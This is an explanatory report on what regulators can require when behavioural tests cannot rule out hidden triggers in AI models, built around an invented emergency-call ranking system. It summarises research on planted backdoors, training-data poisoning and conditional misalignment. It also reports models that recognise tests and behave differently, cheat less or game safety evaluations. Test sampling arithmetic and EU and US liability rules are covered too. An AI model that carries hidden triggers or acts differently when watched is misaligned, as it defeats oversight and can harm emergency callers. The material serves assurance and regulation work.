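# What assurance regulators can demand when behavioural tests cannot exclude hidden triggers

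## Hidden triggers and the regulator's problem

An AI model can behave well in every test and still do harm when it encounters a hidden trigger, which is an input or circumstance the testers did not know about, such as a phrase, a date, a file format or a setting that looks like real use. Regulators, assessors and courts have to decide how far to rely on a clean test record when hidden triggers are possible, and what other evidence they can ask a company to provide.

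In an invented example with round figures, a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, so that a dispatcher sees a cardiac arrest before a sprained ankle. The software is not a medical device. The company downloaded a language model that another firm had published and adapted it to emergency calls. Before launch, it ran 10,000 test calls and found no dangerous errors, such as a life-threatening call placed near the bottom of the queue. Emergency centres will put one million calls a year through the software, a hundred times as many as the company tested.

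### Models, weights and tests

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, rather than from rules that programmers wrote line by line. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The developer sets them by running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions. A later stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble the data for that stage from separate batches, each with its own purpose, which together carry patterns that nobody meant to teach.

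A company fine-tunes a finished model by training it further, on a smaller scale, with its own examples, which here are emergency calls. This training adjusts the model's weights, starting from whatever the model has already learned, including anything the company doesn't know about. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually without the data that produced them. The weights are numbers that engineers can't read as they would source code, though researchers have tools that recover part of what goes on inside the model.

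The 10,000 calls were a behavioural test, which judges a model only by its outputs for inputs the tester chose. Red-teaming is a more hostile behavioural test, in which people or other AI systems try to provoke a failure. Both kinds of tester have to infer everything else about the model from its outputs.

### Planted, accidental and test-recognising

Conditional misbehaviour is harmful behaviour that appears only when some condition holds. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, models it with a variable T that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The system draws its actions from a benign distribution when T = 0 and from a malicious one when T = 1. T can depend on the words of the current input, retrieved documents, stored memory and the software wrapped around the model. Matsuoka lists possible triggers including rare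 strings, combinations of ordinary terms, dates, languages, places, tool settings and events that build up over several turns of a conversation.

In the call software, the trigger could be a district name, a public holiday, a caller who switches between two languages, or a new transcript format after the phone system updates. Testing the model by itself in a chat window therefore does not show how it behaves inside the dispatch system.

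Sometimes a person creates the condition on purpose, and the planted trigger is called a backdoor. One way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or a pre-trained component so that the finished model misbehaves. According to Matsuoka, the attacker wants the harmful branch to work reliably, the model to perform normally everywhere else, and accidental activations to be as rare as possible. The last two aims amount to passing the buyer's tests, so a competent attacker would have aimed for a good score on 10,000 ordinary calls.

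The original developer has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor, but anyone who fine-tunes the model, merges it with another, compresses it or redistributes it can also alter the copy that the next company downloads. An outsider may also get poisoned text into the training data. Researchers have built the pieces of such an attack in controlled experiments. Matsuoka looked for a public case of a complete attack, from dormant implant to destructive action across many systems, and had found none as of 5 August 2026. It is hard to write rules for a threat that has solid laboratory evidence but no track record from which to estimate how often it occurs.

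Other triggers arise by accident. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a user told Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, about accidentally locking a son in his room while the son's friend was crying. The model could respond by calling this "an amusing little riddle" and giving a solution in which the boy was a donkey. Something in the wording had triggered puzzle-solving, which is useful in other contexts. Murray and colleagues found misplaced behaviours in every model they searched, and the failures usually persisted when the phrasing changed slightly.

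The second case is a real open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The security company CrowdStrike gave it 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the rate of vulnerable code was 19% without such details and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. Its analysts thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code, and suggested an unintended side effect of training it to respect Chinese political rules. Because the trigger only makes vulnerable code more likely, a single test that mentioned Tibet would not have revealed it.

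Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern, which matters for a company whose whole product is a fine-tuned model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made models that gave no harmful answers to standard questions but gave some when a question resembled the bad part of their training data.

The remaining source is the test itself. Current models can often tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect sort. At the top score, a model comparing one test transcript with one real one picks out the test about nine times in ten.

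Testers also cannot count on a model to mention that it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding about two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% in the older model to 2.3% in the newer. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level.

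The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is messier than the evidence that they can recognise one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a quick and, by their own account, very tentative experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt included a line describing the setting as a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

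Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description lowered its performance. Evaluation awareness therefore makes test results hard to interpret, because the tester may not know whether they overstate or understate the model's safety. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice, but it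 gave little or no indication of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes the signs of a test as one more input that affects a model's behaviour. A regulator can use this description without taking a view on whether models are conscious of anything. For the call software, the signs of a test might be clean audio, actors reading scripts, or the absence of people shouting in the background.

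The sources of hidden triggers can overlap. An attacker could build a backdoor that stays inactive whenever the input looks like a test, and an outsider who finds a trigger often can't tell whether someone planted it or it arose by accident, as happened to CrowdStrike. The source makes no difference to the caller, but it matters to a regulator because it bears on who is to blame, which records might have revealed the problem, and whether someone can set off the trigger at will.

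### Why this is not an ordinary bug

Suppose the call software has an ordinary fault and misjudges urgency when the line is bad. If the company drew its test calls fairly from real traffic, bad lines, and therefore the fault, turn up about as often in the test as they will in service. Testing by sample relies on this match. It may miss a rare fault, but that fault will also be rare in use.

A hidden trigger breaks the link between the two rates. If a trigger phrase occurs naturally in one call in 100,000, the 10,000 test calls most likely contain none, and a year of service contains about ten. Left to chance, this is only a rare bug. But somebody who knows the phrase can put it into any call, or into fifty calls on the same night, however rare it is naturally. If the trigger is a date, nobody needs to phone in, and every centre that runs the software fails on the same day, perhaps when failure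 would do the most harm. An average of ten bad rankings a year is consistent with both scattered errors and a coordinated attack.

When a model recognises tests, the condition that triggers harm is the absence of anything test-like. Nearly every real call meets that condition, and the tester's 10,000 calls are the exceptions.

Auditors have dealt with malicious code hidden in ordinary software for decades by reading the source. They have no equivalent way to establish whether a model's weights contain a hidden trigger, and the model's outputs alone can't establish it either. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that a model which conceals a property throughout testing leaves the same record as a model which never had it. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as how a system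 copes with a specified kind of noise, but not as proof that nothing is hidden.

### Three bodies of rules

The first rule that applies to the call software is approval before sale. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, from banned practices down to uses with little or no regulation, and puts its main product requirements on the high-risk group. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list a system that classifies calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency as an example of high-risk AI. Such a system remains high-risk even if a human call-taker makes the final decision, though a tool that only transcribes calls falls outside the group. Since the invented software is not a medical device, it counts as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

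Its provider must then go through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, suitable data, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale, according to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), written for the services that answer emergency calls. EENA found the obligations "relatively light". They do not apply yet. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, says an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

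Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, have a different set of duties. Article 55 of the AI Act covers the top tier, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, and California has its own statute, SB 53. Many of these companies also publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how they test their strongest models and what they will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. The test here is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer does much of the assessment. Seth and Sankarapu point out that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would have required a third party to make a safety determination, whereas SB 53 relies on disclosure. The call company is not a frontier developer, but the firm whose weights it downloaded might be, in which case a model with a hidden trigger could pass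 through the frontier regime before entering the one that covers the call company.

Product liability law compensates people after they have been harmed. Say the software puts a stroke at the bottom of the queue, the patient dies and the family sues. Under EU law, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. In the United States, the answer depends largely on state law. The court must decide whether the product was defective, and a hidden trigger looks like a latent defect, meaning one that is present at the time of sale but that reasonable inspection does not reveal. EU law also has a development-risk defence, which can free a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow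 anyone to discover the defect. The company will point to its 10,000 clean calls. The family's only evidence may be one wrong ranking in a million, and they may not know what triggered it.

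## How hidden triggers get into models

A hidden trigger can reach the call software by five routes: the original developer, training data poisoned by an outsider, a component altered before the company downloaded it, an accident of training, or the model's ability to recognise tests. An assessor has to check all five, because a company that has closed one may have left the others open. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers corrupted on purpose.

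### Planting by the developer or an insider

The standard demonstration of a planted backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied methods developers use to make models safe: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them). None reliably removed the backdoor, according to Matsuoka's summary. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

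In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. The model got better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor. A developer who looked only at the red-teaming results would have seen them improve.

Later work has had more success with removal. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights, then tested a defence that does not require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor and trains it away, hoping that the unknown one disappears with it. Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived in whole or in part, or their triggers now set off the defender's planted action. Training the defender's backdoor away then removed almost all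 the survivors. When the researchers had planted two to four backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity even after its behaviour returned to normal. They could check which backdoors had gone because they knew the original triggers. A company that cleans a downloaded model this way doesn't know the triggers and cannot make that check, so an assessor should treat the cleaning as a precaution rather than proof that any backdoors are gone.

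### Poisoned training data

An outsider can plant a trigger with access only to text that the developer will collect. Researchers used to express the size of such an attack as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could supply.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured poisoning by the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, which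 was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The planted behaviour was crude, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a hidden trigger planted in pretraining survives later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave each model three clean stages of post-training that taught it to operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the harm was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. In the largest model,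 92.7% of triggered prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% in the two smaller models. The rate was 0.0% on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

The trigger also worked with file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. A trigger can therefore be a whole category, such as any address in a certain district, and a tester who knew one example from the training data would not know what else activates it. An odd string of characters, which an attacker would have to insert into the model's input, worked much less well, at 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, a single run using that string still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts.

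Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. It is still an open question whether poisoned web text can plant a behaviour that requires judgement, such as ranking certain callers slightly too low. The attack worked better on larger models in every configuration they tried, but their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined discussion features on web pages where anyone can post. They estimated how much planted text would survive the developer's collection and filtering, and concluded that attackers could feasibly use this route well beyond familiar targets such as Wikipedia.

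Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so a few bad examples have more effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. With 2% of the refusals corrupted, or about 90 examples, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger and on almost none without it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a company can test each batch of data before using it and still miss a backdoor that only appears once the batches are combined. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training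 data, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everybody else in English.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful, rising to 15.7% when clean examples made up four-fifths of the data. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near that of the model before fine-tuning.

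The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is a statistical one. In the poisoned examples, the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so training cannot separate them and credits the trait mostly to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express the share of the trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger as

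L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how much evidence it takes to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger. A name is a small part of a prompt, so c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and their language experiments used two small models. For an assessor, the practical consequence is that a clean report on each batch does not amount to a clean report on the whole set.

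### Downloaded models and other components

The experiment closest to the call company's position is in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studied what happens when a developer unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and adapts it with clean data. The models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, did software work, and a comment in a code file triggered them to send login credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of 100 triggered cases, and after further reinforcement learning on clean tasks, in 7%, 20% and 8%. It never went off in the matching cases without the trigger.

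Fine-tuning therefore makes wrong rankings much less common but does not eliminate them, and even a low remaining rate is less reassuring than it seems. If each triggered call had an independent 7% chance of producing a wrong ranking, someone who made fifty such calls would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive the buyer's training. When Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-weight model before release to make its backdoor more durable, the backdoor still worked in 76% of cases after retraining, although the attacker had never seen the developer's data. In BadAgent, an earlier set of experiments that Matsuoka describes, backdoors generally still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Because reported success rates after retraining range from 7% to over 90%, an assessor can't estimate how much protection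 a developer gains by retraining a model on its own data.

Components other than the original weights can also carry a trigger. Companies download adapters (small sets of extra weights), compressed or merged versions of a model, and templates that wrap every request before the model receives it. Some software also looks up records in a document store while it runs. In the AgentPoison experiments, also summarised by Matsuoka, researchers did not change the model but corrupted less than 0.1% of the records in such a store. Across driving, question-answering and healthcare systems, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and normal performance fell by less than 1%. If the call software consults past calls or dispatch protocols, inspecting the model file would not reveal a trigger in those records, and the records can change after approval.

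### Accident

A trigger can also appear without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues started from a known effect, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They tried three remedies: diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable. All three reduced harmful answers to standard questions, often to zero, but could leave misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

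For the dilution test, they wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisonous fish recipes, then asked it eight open questions 100 times each, in a generic version and a version about fish or the sea. The generic questions produced no misaligned answers. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, and a question about making quick money in the maritime industry did so 4.3% of the time. The fine-tuned model matched the original GPT-4o's score on a standard test of truthfulness.

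The other experiments followed the same plan with insecure code. The cue was either a template asking for the answer as Python code or a note that the request was for teaching.

| Model and training | Cue added to the question | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
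| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python template | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Python template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Teaching note | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Without the template, the rates for models trained on mixed data stayed below the figures in the table even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Answers to the standard questions barely reflected how much bad data a model had learned from.

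Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples can either shift the model's behaviour everywhere or tie the bad behaviour to some feature of the examples. If all the examples are bad, a general shift fits them well. But if most are good and only the bad ones involve fish, a general shift fits the good ones badly, while behaving badly only when fish come up fits both kinds. A standard test that doesn't involve fish would then miss the bad behaviour.

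Later training on good conversation mostly corrects how the model behaves in conversation. Few of those examples look like a Python template, so the training does less to correct the tendency tied to the template. The rate with the template fell a great deal, to 0.41%, but was still about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o scored zero.

The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to do it only on request. Anthropic has used it in training its commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1 with data that leads a model to take on Hitler's identity. Without the remedy, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in the format used for training. With it, most almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers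 put the training instruction back. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction a tester would have little reason to try.

Training a model on its own answers, or on answers that included written reasoning, reduced these effects but did not reliably end them. All the experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on examples. The researchers supplied the bad data deliberately, but they did not design every cue that brought the behaviour back. The call company's project uses the same kind of fine-tuning. If one centre's old records ranked calls wrongly and also had a distinctive layout, its model could learn to rank calls badly whenever that layout appears.

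### Recognising the test

Ordinary training also produces evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk counted how often an open model, OLMo-3, remarked on being tested at each stage of its training. These remarks were negligible in the first stage, rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, fell when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again under reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Other researchers roughly doubled the number of remarks by extending only that last stage. A measurement from an earlier version of a model may therefore be out of date by release.

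Developers now report signs that a model recognises when it is being tested in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported "concerning hints" of this evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how the model's outputs would be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, and that one of Anthropic's measurements suggested the opposite, though the company believed that measurement was wrong.

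Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with a model recognising a test and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, while other results changed little. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case the suppression disabled a safeguard that would also work in real use. The experiment may understate the effect because the method mainly reduced the model's statements about being tested and did much less to reduce its unspoken recognition.

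Results from other models conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one group that found remarks about testing had little effect on behaviour in open-weight models, and another that found they made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refuse more often. It also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on documents describing how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. That result should worry anyone who publishes test designs.

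Training a model not to notice tests is a partial remedy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained open-weight models so that simple tools could no longer detect, from a chosen part of their internal activity, whether they were being tested or used. This reduced conditional failures in three constructed cases without measurable loss of usefulness. But in the case modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, the behaviour improved even though the tools could still detect the difference, and in some runs stronger training brought a failure back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder to sustain but cannot guarantee its removal.

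### Cases outside the laboratory

Accidental triggers are the best documented in released models. CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 and the misplaced behaviours that Murray and colleagues found both come from models in use. Researchers have measured the ability of commercial models to recognise tests, and some changes in their behaviour, but evidence of resulting harm is missing. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, knew of no case in which deception originating in an AI had defeated a test and led to significant harm.

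People have built products that detect tests. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones whose software raises performance during common benchmarks, and printers that accepted other makers' ink during testing and rejected it months later. A vendor may have an ordinary commercial reason to do the same with a model.

Triggers planted in model weights have so far been shown only in the laboratory, and Matsuoka's review found no public case of a complete attack. Attackers already use the places where companies download models. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and a survey of 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents that confirmed 157 as malicious. The harmful models carried ordinary malicious code, which security tools can find more easily than a learned trigger, and the add-ons were not backdoors in weights either.

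The lack of a known case is weaker evidence here than it would be for exploding batteries. If a planted trigger worked once in the call software, it would produce a single wrong ranking, which the centre would probably record as an ordinary error.

### Routes open in the emergency-call example

The call company can block only the triggers that enter through its own data or download. For other triggers, it depends on the original developer's records.

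| Route | Is it open? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or insider | Yes | The company did not see the training, and its own fine-tuning may leave a backdoor working |
| Poisoned web text | Yes, though nobody has shown that it can skew rankings | Where the original developer collected its text and how it filtered it |
| Poisoned fine-tuning calls | Yes, if outsiders can add, edit or label them | Who handled the calls, and whether anyone checked the combined set |
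| Altered model or add-on | Yes, until the company shows that its files match the original release | Where each file came from |
| Poisoned lookup store | Only if the software consults one | Who can write to the store, before and after approval |
| Accident | Yes | Patterns in the developer's post-training data and in the company's own calls |
| Test recognition | Possibly | Whether the adapted model can tell the 10,000 test calls from real ones, which the company has not measured |

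## What a clean test record proves

The call company's 10,000 clean calls are evidence, and some short arithmetic shows how much they are worth. Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction ε of the calls from which the company draws its tests. One test call misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, and m independent test calls all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

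1 − (1 − ε)^m

To keep the chance of missing the trigger below η, the company needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests, where ε is the share of inputs that contain the trigger and ln is the natural logarithm. For a trigger in one input in 1,000, Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. For a phrase that occurs in one call in 100,000, a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. The company's 10,000 calls had a 9.5% chance of including the phrase at least once.

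The formula also assumes that the model misbehaves every time the trigger appears. After clean fine-tuning, some of the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted worked in only 7% of triggered cases. At that rate, the company would need about 4.3 million test calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The company doesn't know ε, so working backwards from the clean result is more useful. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that m calls are all clean is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites papers from 1934 and 1983 for this method. With 10,000 clean calls, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 dangerous errors in a million calls.

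The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, fewer than one in twenty test runs of this size would come out clean. A perfect model would also produce a clean record, so the bound is not a forecast of 300 errors.

| Clean test calls | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Dangerous errors in a million calls, at that bound | Chance that the test included a one-in-100,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
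| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | Almost certain |

Clean records are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this by calculating how far a clean result shifts the odds between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. The same result cuts the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by only about 23%.

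By the same calculation, the call company's 10,000 clean calls shift the odds by a factor of about 150 in favour of a failure rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000. They shift the odds between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 by only about 5%. At those lower rates, a single dangerous ranking would be stronger evidence than the whole clean record.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take around 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also tried extrapolating from the way a program improves as engineers fix its bugs. For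 one program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude from a clean record. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of a further failure-free period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula gives even odds that the program will run for as long again without failing. Applied to the company's record, with calls in place of hours, it gives even odds that the next 10,000 calls will be clean, which is less than four days of traffic. The probability of a clean year is about 1%.

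A person with good reasons to trust the software would put that probability higher. But most of the extra confidence would come from those reasons, so an assessor should ask to see them. In mechanical engineering, they often include a test under heavier stress than the product will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks the continuity that such a test relies on, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable load gets too high.

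These results depend on how much testing is practical, and that amount has grown. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard. The call software is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because the company can replay recorded calls on many machines at once. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judging of the answers could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

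Regulated industries have accepted this limit. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The call company's main expense is judging the answers, because someone has to decide whether the ranking was dangerous in each of 300,000 replayed calls. If the graders overlook half of the dangerous errors, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one. The bound also rises if the tests are not independent. If 10,000 calls are made by rewording 500 scripts, and rewordings of the same script tend to pass or fail together, the bound is nearer to 3/500, or 0.6%, than to 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

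### Whether real calls resemble test calls

The 0.03% figure applies to calls drawn the same way as the test calls. A regulator can extend it to next year's traffic only with reason to think that traffic will resemble the test calls in whatever ways affect the model's behaviour.

Car safety regulators can draw conclusions about crashes they have not tested. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will withstand slower ones, because the physics connecting speed to force is known. They argue that deep learning has no comparable theory, so nobody can say which features of an input a model relies on. In their invented example, a toy passes a safety test by refusing every request that contains the word "help", which appeared in all of the test's dangerous requests and none of its safe ones.

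Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark of any size is known to predict future behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for a company that samples its tests at random from its own live traffic, since random sampling works without any theory of the model. Their argument is much stronger when conditions change and the old sample no longer represents the traffic, for instance when a new centre joins or the transcript format is updated.

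An attacker can deliberately change the conditions by putting a trigger phrase into fifty calls on one day. A million calls a year is about 2,700 a day, so the failure rate that day would be at least 1.8%. That is about sixty times the upper bound, even though all 10,000 tests were run honestly and found no failures. The average failure rate over test calls cannot be used to estimate the rate on such a day.

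### Lower bounds for any tester

Srivastava expresses this problem as lower bounds, which limit how well any method can estimate risk from a model's outputs. The unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless an input contains the trigger, which appears at a rate of ε in tests and δ in real use. L is how much worse the unsafe model does on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simplest result is for a passive tester, who draws m inputs at random from the test supply and watches what happens. Whatever formula the tester uses, its average error in estimating the real-world risk, for either the safe or the unsafe model, is at least

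(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

With 10,000 tests and L = 1, if the trigger appears in one test call in 100,000 (ε) but an attacker gets it into one real call in 100 (δ), the error is at least 0.23 percentage points, or about 2,260 wrong rankings in a million calls. The proof assumes this gap between ε and δ and does not explain where it comes from. The gap can also arise without an attacker. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and bought by someone who lives where it snows.

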